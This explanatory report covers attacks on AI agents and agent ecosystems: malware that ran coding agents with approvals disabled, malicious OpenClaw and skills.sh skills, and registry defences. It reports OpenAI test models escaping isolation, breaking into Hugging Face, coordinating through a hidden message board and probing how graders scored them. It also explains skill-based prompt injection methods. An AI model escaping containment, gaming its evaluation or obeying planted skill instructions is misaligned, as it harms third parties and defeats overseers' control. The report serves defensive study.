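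Lock files offer similar protection. They record the exact version and checksum of every dependency, so a new release cannot be installed until someone updates the file. The LiteLLM figures suggest that about half of installs had no such protection.

### Where the waves reached agents

The first well-known attack that involved agents was on Nx, a popular tool for managing large JavaScript projects. In August 2025, attackers published altered versions of Nx to npm. The install script collected credentials, as in other attacks, but it also looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon's Q. If it found one, it ran the agent with permission checks switched off and asked it in plain English to find files that might hold passwords or cryptocurrency wallets. The malware then posted what it had gathered to public repositories under the victims' GitHub accounts.

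The attackers did not need a flaw in any of the agents, because any program that runs with a user's rights can switch off an agent's approval prompts, just as the user can. Approvals protect against the model's mistakes and against hostile text, but they offer little protection against malware already on the machine. The attackers also gained a flexible search tool that they did not have to write, and a request in ordinary English may look less suspicious to a malware scanner than code that searches for passwords.

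In February 2026, the attack on Cline that had begun with a hidden instruction in a bug report led to an altered release on npm. The attacker published it with a stolen publishing token, and its install script installed OpenClaw, another agent. The direct harm was probably small, because a new copy of OpenClaw has no access to chat or email accounts until someone connects them. But OpenClaw is legitimate software, so a scanner looking for known malware would have found nothing. Trusted publishing would have removed the need for a long-lived token, and npm's new default would have stopped the install script from running.

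Attackers do not yet seem to focus on people who build with AI. Packages that targeted AI developers' credentials made up only 1% to 4% of Databricks' monthly totals, with no clear rise. Agents are more exposed through the ordinary packages they install while programming, often ones their users have never heard of.

Commercial agents have weaker safeguards during installation than at other times. If Codex gets permission to download a package, the install script also runs outside the sandbox. In OpenAI's cloud, a malicious package could read the secrets still present during setup. Claude Code's sandbox and classifier together would keep an install script from contacting an attacker's server, but they would not help much if the install command also needed access to GitHub, where Shai-Hulud published its victims' secrets.

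## How did malicious skills and plugins spread among agent users?

Attackers mostly published malicious skills under useful-sounding names in open registries, where users installed them. *ClawHavoc* (2026), an audit of OpenClaw's registry ClawHub by the security company Koi, found that 341 of 2,857 skills were malicious and that 335 of those belonged to one campaign. ClawHub began scanning skills within a week, but some malicious ones still got through. By the summer, attackers were also reaching users of commercial coding agents through skills.sh, a registry run by Vercel.

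### Why a skill differs from a package

A skill's instructions and a short description are in a text file called SKILL.md. The agent first loads only the description, then reads the full instructions when a task seems to call for them. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that 88.5% of the 31,132 skills they analysed had no scripts.

Unlike an npm package, which does harm through its code, a skill can do harm through its text alone, because the agent that follows the text already has the user's credentials and can run commands. Liu and colleagues give the example of a skill with an instruction to summarise the user's SSH keys in the agent's reply. A scanner that looks for malicious code would miss this instruction.

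Unit 42 found two skills on ClawHub that used agents for financial gain. One, money-radar, posed as an adviser on banks, brokerages and crypto exchanges. Before answering any financial question, the agent had to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server and recommend them through the publisher's referral links. The publisher could change the recommendations without changing the skill. The other, letssendit, directed agents to pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet. The operator could then buy a new token cheaply before the agents received any, and outside buyers could mistake the coordinated activity for real demand.

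Users also approve a skill only once. Liu and colleagues call the mismatch between what users approve and what a skill does the "consent gap". They cite a December 2025 demonstration by Cato Networks, in which a skill presented as a tool for making animated images downloaded and ran ransomware.

Plugins are larger add-ons that can contain programs as well as instructions. OpenClaw runs plugins with the same permissions as the gateway, so a malicious plugin could do harm without misleading the model.

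### The ClawHavoc campaign

Koi began its audit in late January 2026 and published the results on 1 February, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). Koi researcher Oren Yomtov reviewed every skill on ClawHub with the help of his own OpenClaw agent and checked each finding himself. The campaign was already under way. On 2 February, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal reported in *From Automation to Infection* (2026) that it had detected hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills over the previous few days.

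The 335 skills had professional-looking documentation with a prerequisites section that asked users to first install another program, which was the malware. On Macs it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It collects saved passwords, browser data, SSH keys, Telegram sessions, documents and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. Windows users got a trojan that could record what they typed.

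The attackers chose names that people were likely to search for. Koi counted 111 fake cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities and 28 automatic updaters. Another 29 had names resembling that of ClawHub's own command-line program. The attackers also inflated download counts and ratings so that their skills ranked above legitimate ones.

The other six skills worked differently. Two contained working code with a hidden backdoor that opened during normal use. One posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's configuration file, which can hold its keys, to an outside address.

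Publishing on ClawHub required only a SKILL.md file and an account at least a week old. By 5 February the Chinese security company Antiy had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677 of them. OpenSourceMalware's *Clawdbot Skills Ganked Your Crypto* noted that the attackers could succeed without a technical flaw because they had persuasive documentation and a registry that didn't review what it published.

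Most of the malicious skills did not exploit capabilities specific to agents. *MalSkillBench* (2026) classified 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 607 of them (86.3%) relied on a fake prerequisite. The sample came mainly from a few large campaigns, and the skills did things already familiar from malicious packages, such as stealing credentials. However, skills that cause harm through instructions alone may be under-represented because they are harder to recognise.

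The agent's defaults still affected the risk. An OpenClaw agent that followed the documentation could have installed the malware without asking, while Codex would have needed the user's approval for the download.

### What share of skills was malicious?

The 12% figure often given for malicious skills on ClawHub comes from Koi, which had found 341 among 2,857 skills as of about 1 February. By 16 February, Koi had found 824, but the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the share had fallen below 8%. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites Cisco for a count of over 800 malicious skills, or about 20% of the registry. Those figures imply a registry of roughly 4,000 skills, so the percentage probably combines a later count of malicious skills with an earlier count of all skills.

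Antiy's total was higher than Koi's even though it was eleven days older, possibly because the two companies counted copies differently. *Technical Report* (2026), a scan that confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand, notes that attackers republish the same skill under new names and accounts. It counts each copy separately.

Later, broader surveys found much smaller shares. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), a study by the OpenClaw Foundation and the chip company NVIDIA, reported that ClawHub's automated review had judged 206 of 67,453 skills malicious. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026) reported that the antivirus company ESET had found more than 3,000 malicious skills among roughly 900,000.

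The often-cited figure of 26% is the share of skills with at least one weakness, not the share that were malicious. It comes from a survey by Liu and colleagues, and Chang, Narajala and Habler of Cisco quoted it when they announced a scanner for skills. Liu and colleagues collected the skills in December 2025 from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, not from ClawHub. Many of the weaknesses were careless habits, such as not pinning the version of a dependency. Some of the behavior counted as a weakness was legitimate, because security testing tools need to do dangerous things.

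| Share | Date | What it counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1 February 2026 | 341 malicious of all 2,857 skills on ClawHub | Koi |
| 17% | early February 2026 | skills with malicious payloads among those Bitdefender analysed | Unit 42 |
| under 8% | 16 February 2026 | 824 malicious, against over 10,700 skills on ClawHub | Koi |
| 0.3% | 31 May 2026 | 206 of 67,453 ClawHub skills that an automated review judged malicious | Koc and colleagues |
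| 0.3% | first half of 2026 | over 3,000 of about 900,000 skills that ESET judged malicious | Expert Insights |
| 0.16% | published 2026 | 157 of 98,380 skills from public registries, confirmed by their behaviour | *SKILLLITE* |
| 26% | December 2025 | 8,126 of 31,132 skills with at least one weakness, malicious or not | Liu and colleagues |

Part of the drop in ClawHub's share of malicious skills, from 12% to 0.3%, is real, because OpenClaw removed known malicious skills and the registry grew more than twentyfold. But Koc and colleagues warn against using their data to estimate how common malicious skills are, because a model judged the skills and no person confirmed its verdicts. The 206 skills judged malicious also include some that did not target the people who installed them, such as one that bypasses websites' bot checks.

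Liu and colleagues found patterns that strongly suggest malice in 5.2% of skills, about thirty times the share that behavioural tests later confirmed as malicious in the larger collection. Either most of the suspicious patterns were innocent or the tests missed many attacks, and the two figures aren't enough to tell which.

### How ClawHub responded

At first ClawHub relied mainly on user reports. Anyone signed in could report a skill, and the registry automatically hid it once more than three people had done so. According to Penligent's *OpenClaw + VirusTotal*, OpenClaw announced on 7 February, six days after Koi's disclosure, that VirusTotal would scan every skill. The service checks for known malware, and a language model summarises what the skill's code does. Skills judged harmless were approved automatically, suspicious ones got a warning, and malicious ones could no longer be downloaded.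 The service also rescanned every active skill daily. Steinberger and his co-authors warned that harmful instructions in ordinary language would not trigger a virus signature.

OpenClaw later added ClawScan, in which a Codex agent reviews each skill for risks specific to agents. On 1 June it announced two additions with NVIDIA, SkillSpector and Skill Cards. SkillSpector scans for hidden instructions, excessive permissions and differences between a skill's description and its behavior. A Skill Card shows who published the skill, where it came from, what it can do and what ClawScan found. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub verifies this information itself. Koc and colleagues describe signing each skill as a further step that has been proposed but is not yet in place.

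OpenClaw's *Security Audits* explains how users should read audit results. One label rates how worrying the findings are, from "Pass" to "Malicious", and another rates how much power the skill would have. A skill that publishes posts for its owner may therefore need review without being malicious, and a "Pass" does not guarantee that a skill is safe. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* describes the responses to suspected problems, which range from hiding a listing while moderators investigate to banning its publisher. People can also claim an organisation's name that someone else has registered. The need for this was clear by June, when *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) reported on the misuse of publisher names.

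These measures did not stop even familiar attacks. Unit 42 studied ClawHub from February to May and in June reported five malicious skills that were still available. Two posed as assistants for the trading site TradingView and installed programs that stole data from Macs. Their fake prerequisite closely matched the one in ClawHavoc, yet ClawHub's audit passed one skill and gave no verdict on the other. A third contained a file padded to 22 MB, which is larger than many scanners will read. The security company JFrog had disclosed that skill in March, but it was still available in mid-May. The other two were money-radar and letssendit. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned their publishers after Unit 42 reported them.

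Unit 42's parent company sells protection against such skills and now lists Koi's product among its own, so Unit 42's and Koi's reports are not fully independent of each other. But OpenClaw acted on the findings, and Unit 42 published enough detail for others to check them.

Even better scanners cannot detect, at publication, later changes to a web page that a skill tells the agent to read. In June, a security company published a harmless-looking skill that told the agent to fetch further instructions from such a page. Hoppe (2026) describes in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* how the skill passed every marketplace check before the company changed the page. The skill's own files stayed the same, so rescanning them daily would have shown nothing new. The money-radar skill exploited the same weakness for profit.

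### The cost of wrong flags

In one month in the spring, OpenClaw's team closed more than 700 moderation issues on ClawHub. According to OpenClaw, about 460 of them, roughly two-thirds, were appeals from authors whose skills the automatic scanner had wrongly marked as suspicious. The scanner's error rate can't be calculated from these figures because the total number of skills flagged that month is unknown.

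Koc and colleagues' data from the end of May help explain why. ClawHub rated 37.8% of skills suspicious and only 0.3% malicious. One of the suspicious skills, from a known OpenClaw maintainer, controls a television. Its description did not make clear all the ways it could send commands to the television, so the warning was reasonable even though nobody meant harm.

The three scanners rarely agreed. Of the flagged skills, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 malicious skills and SkillSpector only 14, because malware is usually in bundled code while SkillSpector mainly examines instructions and permissions. Requiring all three to agree would cut false alarms but miss most malicious skills, while acting on any single flag would affect more than half the registry.

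There are too many doubtful cases for human reviewers to settle. Liu and colleagues' annotators spent 15 to 30 minutes on each skill. At that pace, checking ClawHub's 25,504 suspicious skills once would take one person roughly three to six years of full-time work. ClawHub instead uses a model to weigh the scanners' results, and a quarter of its malicious verdicts were for skills that no scanner had flagged. If more than a third of skills carry a warning, users may learn to ignore it, a problem similar to approval fatigue.

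### Skills and connectors for commercial agents

Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI use the same general format for skills, so malicious skills are not limited to OpenClaw. When Liu and colleagues collected their sample, the two marketplaces they studied gathered skills from public code repositories without requiring a security review. Anthropic's documentation advised users to install skills only from trusted sources and to audit any others thoroughly. This leaves most of the checking to users, who may not be able to tell whether a script is safe.

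Anthropic also runs a directory of connectors, which link Claude to outside services. It reviews connectors against listing criteria before adding them but says it does not audit their security. This is a weaker assurance than ClawHub's scanning, though connectors often belong to identifiable companies, whereas ClawHavoc came from accounts that anyone could open. Scanning a connector would also be less informative, because its owner can change the service after the listing is approved.

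Earlier commercial stores had the same problem. Koc and colleagues cite a study of more than 90,000 skills for Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, which found weak vetting and showed that developers could change how a skill worked after it was approved.

The clearest cases of malicious entries in a commercial registry come from skills.sh. On 6 August 2026, Zenity (2026) reported finding dozens of malicious skills in public registries. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that attackers had copied existing skills and later added code that stole credentials, and that one family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads. That figure probably overstates the number of victims, since the harmful code was added later and attackers can inflate download counts. Chang and colleagues had already described a data-stealing skill pushed to first place in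 OpenClaw's registry. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills Zenity had found, but anyone who had installed one still had to delete it.

Another campaign has targeted users of coding agents since July. The attacker published "improved" versions of popular skills, and these versions install a Windows trojan. Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* describes how owners can check their computers. ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that the security company AIR found 487 public repositories with the malware on 26 November. Of these, 413 were forks, so the total reflects how freely people copy skills more than how many attackers there were. Twenty were genuine developers' projects that the attacker had altered with a stolen GitHub token. One malicious skill was still listed on skills.sh, where three independent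 audits had marked it "PASS".

An official store protects users only if their agents look for skills and plugins there. Island's *AgentBaiting* reports tests in which Claude Code, Gemini and ChatGPT each brought up malicious repositories when searching for a new skill or MCP server, without being given a link. An agent could treat the attacker's page as ordinary documentation and pass its installation instructions to the user, who may trust the agent's recommendation more than a stranger's web page.

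### Which registry defences carry over?

After its first major attack, ClawHub adopted malware scanning much faster than npm and PyPI adopted many of their defences. It took four months to add provenance, which is still quick compared with those older registries. ClawHub could move quickly partly because other registries had already worked out what to do and VirusTotal had a scanning service ready to use.

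| Defence | On ClawHub | What it can do for skills |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning for malware | since 7 February 2026 | catches much bundled malware, but misses harmful instructions and content loaded later |
| Reporting and removal | from the early months | stops new downloads, but leaves installed copies in place |
| Provenance | Skill Cards since 1 June 2026 | shows who published a skill, not whether its instructions are safe |
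| Signing | proposed | would reveal changes to the skill's files, but not to pages it links to |
| Blocking install scripts | no direct equivalent | the agent can follow the written instructions and run the commands itself |

Losing the last of these, npm's new defence against worms, matters most. A skill works by having the agent follow its instructions, so a registry cannot disable them without making the skill useless. The agent's harness has to limit what the skill can do, for instance by running its commands in a sandbox without network access.

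Waiting a few days before installing a new release also helps less than it does on npm and PyPI, because some malicious skills stay available much longer. The padded skill stayed on ClawHub for weeks after its public disclosure, and the fake coding skills had been circulating for about four months when AIR published its findings. Pinning a skill's version would protect users from malicious code added in an update, as happened on skills.sh, but not from a changed web page.

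Running a skill in an isolated environment and watching what it does would reveal more than reading its files. Zenity found dozens of malicious skills this way. Koc and colleagues consider such tests the most accurate signal, but say they are expensive and hard to run across a whole registry. Testing before publication would still have missed the skill Hoppe describes, because the page it linked to was harmless at the time.

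ClawHub has also adopted a disclosure policy that is more common among commercial services. Because ClawHub runs on OpenClaw's own servers, OpenClaw does not by default publish flaws in the service unless users were affected or need to act, for instance by replacing a password. Users can inspect the code of the agent on their own machine, but they have to trust OpenClaw to tell them when a flaw in ClawHub has put them at risk.

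## What happens after an agent is compromised or does damage?

A company that hosts an agent can cut off an attacker, replace credentials and change the software without waiting for its customers. When someone compromises an OpenClaw agent, the maintainers can publish a fix and instructions, but the owner has to do everything else. Companies can therefore respond faster. However, one failure at a company can reach all its customers, and outsiders usually depend on the company's own account of what happened. Amazon and OpenAI had to correct or extend their first accounts of serious incidents within about a week.

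### Who can act at each stage

A full response means detecting the problem, containing it, fixing the cause, telling the people affected and publishing an account of what happened. Who can carry out these stages depends more on who runs the agent's harness than on who wrote it.

| Stage | OpenClaw on the owner's machine | A company's agent on the user's machine | An agent on a company's servers |
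|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | the owner | the user or an employer's security team | the company |
| Contain | the owner | the user, while the company can revoke keys and withdraw a version | the company |
| Fix | the maintainers write the fix and the owner installs it | the company writes the fix and often installs it automatically | the company |
| Tell users | the maintainers, through public notices | the company | the company |
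| Publish an account | the maintainers for flaws, the owner for a break-in | the company | the company |

When an agent does damage by accident, there is often no attacker to lock out and no faulty code to repair. If it deletes its owner's photos, for example, the owner needs a backup, whichever product the agent came from.

### What an OpenClaw owner has to do

OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* describes what the owner should do if a stranger takes control of the receipt-finding agent. The owner first stops the gateway, limits it to connections from the same computer and blocks risky chats. The owner then replaces the gateway's password or token, the secrets on any other device that can call the gateway, and the credentials for chat apps and model providers.

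Next, the owner reads the logs and the agent's session transcripts, looks for recent settings changes that widened access, and reruns OpenClaw's audit command until no critical findings remain. Anyone who wants to report the incident should also record the software version, what the attacker sent and what the agent did.

These steps are sensible, but they may not cover all the damage. An attacker who could run commands as the owner may also have copied SSH keys and saved browser passwords, but the guide's list of credentials to replace covers only those that OpenClaw uses. Its audit steps also leave out the agent's memory files, where a planted instruction could survive both a restart and a new password.

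The evidence may also be incomplete. OpenClaw writes its log to a temporary folder by default, and many systems clear that folder when they restart. It keeps transcripts in the owner's home directory, where a hijacked agent running outside a sandbox could change them. O'Reilly, the penetration tester who found exposed control panels, warned that an attacker who controlled the gateway could also hide messages from the owner and alter the agent's replies (Krebs on Security). An owner who follows the agent only through a chat app might notice nothing wrong.

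OpenAI lets business users of Codex export logs of prompts, approval decisions, command results and blocked network connections to a central system, where they would be harder for a hijacked session to alter. When OpenAI's security software flags unusual Codex activity within the company, an AI agent compares the alert with these logs and sends its analysis to the security team. The logs help the team tell an attack from an honest mistake because they include what the user asked for. They are probably much less useful to someone using Codex alone at home, without a security team.

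### What the maintainers can do

According to OpenClaw's *Incident response*, the maintainers learn of problems from private reports, public issues and automated checks of the project's code and dependencies. None of these monitors running installations, so the maintainers find out about a break-in only if somebody tells them.

The maintainers then rate the problem on a four-level scale. The top level covers a compromise of OpenClaw's own code or releases, a flaw that attackers are already using, and a bypass of the trust boundary that needs no login and has serious effects. For the top two levels, the maintainers prepare a patched release as fast as practical. Fixes for less serious problems wait for a normal release. An accident such as the deletion of Summer Yue's email would probably not be rated.

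After fixing a flaw, the maintainers briefly review the timeline, the root cause, why nobody caught the flaw earlier and how to prevent a repeat. The process does not require them to publish this review. They communicate through GitHub advisories, release notes and messages to the person who reported the flaw, so an owner who never looks at the project's pages may not hear about the flaw.

### How many owners installed the fix?

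Version 2026.1.29, released at the end of January, fixed the flaw that let a malicious web page take over a gateway. Techzine reported that most of the instances SecurityScorecard had found were still running older versions. On 9 February, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the firm had counted 12,812 instances open to remote code execution, about a third of those in its scan.

The security vendor Strobes grouped exposed control panels by the product name they displayed:

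- 39.5% were still called Clawdbot.
- 38.5% were called Moltbot.
- 22% were called OpenClaw.

The final name came at about the same time as the January fixes, so Strobes concluded that the 78% of panels with an older name were probably unpatched. A panel with an old name very probably lacks those fixes, but one with the new name may still lack later ones.

These snapshots show that many owners had not updated soon after the release, but not how quickly those owners updated later. They also cover only gateways that a scanner could reach, whose owners had often ignored advice to keep them off the internet. Owners who kept the default local setting may have updated sooner, or may have seen less need to update.

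Later figures cited by Li and colleagues do not show that owners had installed the fix. The figures are more than 15,000 directly exploitable instances and a total of over 500,000, which would put the exploitable share at about 3%, but the two numbers appear to come from different scans made weeks apart.

Anthropic was able to force Claude Code users off an old version because the program depends on Anthropic's service. OpenClaw's maintainers can't do the same, since a gateway can keep running old code with any of several model providers. They have instead tried to make updating less of a burden, because frequent releases that sometimes broke features had given owners a reason to delay updates.

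OpenClaw's *On the Road to LTS* introduced monthly "extended-stable" releases, which receive security and reliability fixes from later versions. LTS stands for long-term support, which the project presents as its eventual goal. The first extended-stable release, 2026.6.33, was based on version 2026.6.11. Owners can get fixes without taking every new feature, but support is guaranteed for only one month, so they still have to change versions regularly. They also need a second command, besides the basic installation command, to stay on this channel for future updates.

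Since September, OpenClaw has also blocked updates when a known problem would leave the agent unable to restart. In its *Release notes*, it promises a clearer way to recover when an update fails. Its checklist for owners who open their gateways to the network includes steps for reversing the change.

### Official warnings about OpenClaw

Government agencies can reach people who do not follow a project's announcements. In early 2026, Belgium's Centre for Cybersecurity warned about critical flaws in OpenClaw and stressed how much of the system the agent could reach, according to Techzine. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) warned that OpenClaw may send users' messages, files and emails to outside model providers without their explicit awareness, and that skills on public marketplaces may not undergo rigorous checks. Updates cannot fully remove the data-sharing risk for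 owners whose model runs on someone else's servers.

On 9 March 2026, Western Australia's government security operations centre (WASOC) told administrators to install OpenClaw's fixes for critical vulnerabilities within the state's expected timeframes. It had received no reports of attacks through these flaws on state government networks (WASOC, *OpenClaw Critical Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

The notice's advice was also out of date when it was issued. It lists versions before 2026.1.29 as vulnerable, but an administrator who updated only to that version would still have been exposed to ClawJacked, which OpenClaw had fixed eleven days before the notice. The notice's link for the fix leads to a different domain from the one OpenClaw uses for its announcements and documentation. After a campaign in which fake installation instructions spread malware, an official notice should link to the project's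 own site.

### Amazon Q: a bad release from a trusted company

Companies can push a fix to many users at once, and an attacker who gets into the release process can spread harmful code the same way. On 13 July 2025, someone inserted a prompt into the open-source code of Amazon Q Developer's Visual Studio Code extension. The prompt told the agent to delete local files, according to CyberInsider. The change went out in version 1.84.0 of the extension, which had nearly one million installs, according to TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked*, though probably fewer people received that version.

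The news site 404 Media first reported the incident, and AWS, Amazon's cloud division, published a notice on 23 July. At first, AWS described a "potentially unapproved code modification" that someone had "attempted" and stated that no end users were affected. Two days later, AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explained that an access token in the build system had broader rights than it should have. The attacker used it to add malicious code, which the build system automatically included in a release. The code did reach customers, but a syntax error kept it from running.

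AWS replaced the credentials, removed the malicious code, released version 1.85.0 and withdrew 1.84.0. It could not remove copies that people had already installed, so it told them to update and to replace any versions derived from 1.84.0. None of Amazon's controls had stopped the release, and users came to no harm because the attacker had made a mistake.

Outsiders could check part of this account because the extension's code was public. The security researcher Michael Bargury reconstructed the timeline from GitHub's public logs. If the code had been closed, it would have been harder to discover that the first notice understated what happened.

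### Two intrusions at AI companies

In a supply-chain attack on 11 May 2026, attackers compromised TanStack, a widely used open-source library, and the malicious code then reached two computers inside OpenAI, according to Developments Today's *OpenAI says TanStack attack reached two employee devices*. OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had accessed customer data, compromised production systems or taken its intellectual property.

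OpenAI changed the certificates that identify its Mac apps as genuine without waiting for proof of misuse, because someone with a stolen certificate could make malware look like an OpenAI product. The apps were on users' own machines, so users had to update them, and OpenAI gave them a deadline.

In October, the security startup Cathedral reported that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under twelve hours through flaws in other companies' software. Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), citing The Washington Post, lists meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages among the data the agents reached. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) names sales, HR and IT as the areas involved.

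Anthropic confirmed that the intrusion gave limited access to internal information. It said that users' conversations with Claude, its source code and its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) were safe. It had detected part of the activity before Cathedral reported it and blocked the access the same day. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) adds that the intrusion exposed some customers' contact and account details. Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking its bug bounty rules and overstating the risk, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

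Cathedral and Anthropic agree that the agents got in but disagree about how much it mattered. Both have an interest in their own version, since Cathedral sells security and Anthropic sells a product that customers trust with their data. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without the logs. Anthropic also said it detected "part" of the activity, which leaves open how much its monitoring missed. Still, the same-day response shows an advantage of having a security team, because an OpenClaw owner who was asleep or travelling could have left the intruder connected for much longer.

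### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The most thoroughly investigated incident of 2026 happened during an internal test rather than in a product on sale. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in what it considered an isolated environment, and had deliberately switched off some of its usual safeguards. The models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The public learned about the incident in stages, from several organisations.

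Hugging Face disclosed the break-in first, without knowing which company's models were responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the models were its own. Altman called it "a significant security incident" on social media (quoted in Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

A week later, OpenAI added that the models had also accessed four accounts on four other services during the incident. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had named the third-party software through which the models escaped, which Hugging Face had described only in general terms. OpenAI also said that the unreleased model involved was an internal prototype, which it had since deactivated and made inaccessible to its researchers. On 31 July, ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) reported that the incident had affected more organisations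 than OpenAI first disclosed.

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August revealed that the company had missed an earlier chance to act. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through OpenAI's network, but decided not to stop the test. In July, OpenAI credited its security team with discovering the break-in and did not mention this alert, though it may not yet have connected the two.

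OpenAI also let two employees of METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examine the models' behaviour at its offices for a total of six days. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a repost of their report, states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

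They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, whereas OpenAI's first account had emphasised their efforts to obtain the solutions. The difference affects the remedy, because hiding the answers more securely would not stop agents that are trying to learn how graders will judge them.

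The investigation concentrated on 7 to 13 July, after the first alert, so it gives less independent evidence about the decision to let the test continue. The Decoder reports that METR itself has argued for broader investigations after such incidents, to establish which safeguards were active, whether the models deceived people, and whether particular training runs had taught them the behaviour. METR expects such investigations to take weeks or months and to require deep access to the company's systems.

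### What the published accounts reveal

Nine days after OpenAI's first disclosure, Anthropic reported similar but smaller incidents from its own tests. It had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, across three incidents, in which Claude had reached real systems outside the test. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation. A partner had mistakenly left tests connected to the internet, although the models had been told they were offline.

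| Incident | Cause given | Who was affected | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | an access token with too many rights | people who installed the bad version, though its code failed to run | new credentials, a clean version and withdrawal of the bad one |
| OpenAI and TanStack, May 2026 | malicious code in an open-source library | two employees' computers | new certificates and an update for Mac apps |
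| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | models escaped a test through an unknown flaw in third-party software | Hugging Face and accounts on other services | stricter controls on tests, and a locked prototype |
| Anthropic's tests, July 2026 | a partner's misconfiguration | outside organisations, which Anthropic notified | real-time monitoring, stronger sandboxes and tighter training controls |
| Anthropic and Cathedral, October 2026 | flaws in third-party business software | staff and some customers | blocked access |

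The remedies for Anthropic's tests come from eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026).

AWS's corrected notice gives the most practical explanation of a cause, since any agent maker can check whether its own build system has a token with excessive rights. Anthropic's report on its tests is the most useful on scale, because it gives the number of runs the company searched as well as the number of incidents. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that rate applies only to those tests, not to ordinary use of Claude.

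Anthropic later widened the search, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four cases came from tests built by the same partner. A company that holds transcripts can search them for damage nobody has reported, but OpenClaw's maintainers can't, because the transcripts stay on owners' machines. This protects owners' privacy, but it also means an OpenClaw advisory can list exactly which versions have a flaw without showing how many people an attacker reached.

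Readers still have to trust a company's description of its own records. They had more evidence in the Hugging Face case because a second organisation had been harmed and published its own findings, and because OpenAI gave outside investigators access. In the TanStack case, the finding that customer data was untouched relies on OpenAI's own account.

State governments have also demanded information from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15 states that accuses the company of inadequate safeguards. It says OpenAI "released" the experimental model, but OpenAI says it used the model only internally. On 24 August, Alabama announced a subpoena for information in the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

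A subpoena can force a company to hand over records it would rather keep private. Someone harmed by their own OpenClaw agent usually already has the main records but has little chance of compensation, because OpenClaw's MIT licence provides the software without any warranty and the owner chose the agent's settings.

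## Does the same model behave more safely in a commercial product?

The same model sometimes behaves more safely in a commercial product, but not consistently. In one 2026 experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell for attacks far less often in Claude Code than in OpenClaw, while GPT-5.4 did no better in Codex than in OpenClaw. In another experiment, GPT-5.6-Sol resisted attacks best in Codex, almost as well in OpenClaw and much less well in Claude Code.

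OpenClaw owners can connect their agent to the same models that Anthropic and OpenAI use in their products. If a model behaves differently in OpenClaw than in those products, the cause must be the harness, the settings, the tasks or chance. If safety came mostly from the model, owners could get most of it by paying for a better one, but if it came mostly from the harness, they would have to change their settings or software.

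### What a fair test holds fixed

A fair test runs the same version of a model in every harness, with the same tasks, hostile text and access to files and accounts. It uses one rule for deciding whether harm occurred and repeats the runs because a model's output varies. It also counts how many ordinary tasks the agent completes, since an agent that refused everything would look perfectly safe.

The tester also has to choose the settings. Running each product at its defaults shows how much protection a new user gets. Giving every product the same broad permissions shows how well the rest of the harness protects the model, for instance through how it stores and presents text.

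Many published comparisons can't answer this question. The Trajectory Labs test that Anthropic commissioned compared Claude models in Claude Code with an OpenAI model in Codex, so it can't separate the effect of the model from that of the product. *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026) covers both an open-source and a commercial agent, but it tests how well a judge classifies recorded runs as safe or unsafe.

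### One model in several harnesses at default settings

The closest test of what new users get is RedClaw-Bench, from *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which ran each harness at its official defaults. Most of its 330 cases concern files that an agent reloads in every session, such as its instructions, memory and skills. In 150 cases, hostile text in an email, web page or document is meant to make the agent write a lasting instruction into those files or install a malicious skill. Another 150 start with the instruction already there and test whether the agent does harm during an ordinary task. The other 30 are prompt injections that work within a single session. Every case ran in its own container.

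| Model | Agent | Attack planted a lasting instruction | Agent carried out a planted instruction | Ordinary tasks completed, in the two sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | OpenClaw | 62.0% | 69.3% | 76.0% and 81.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | ZeroClaw | 18.7% | 30.0% | 75.3% and 64.0% |
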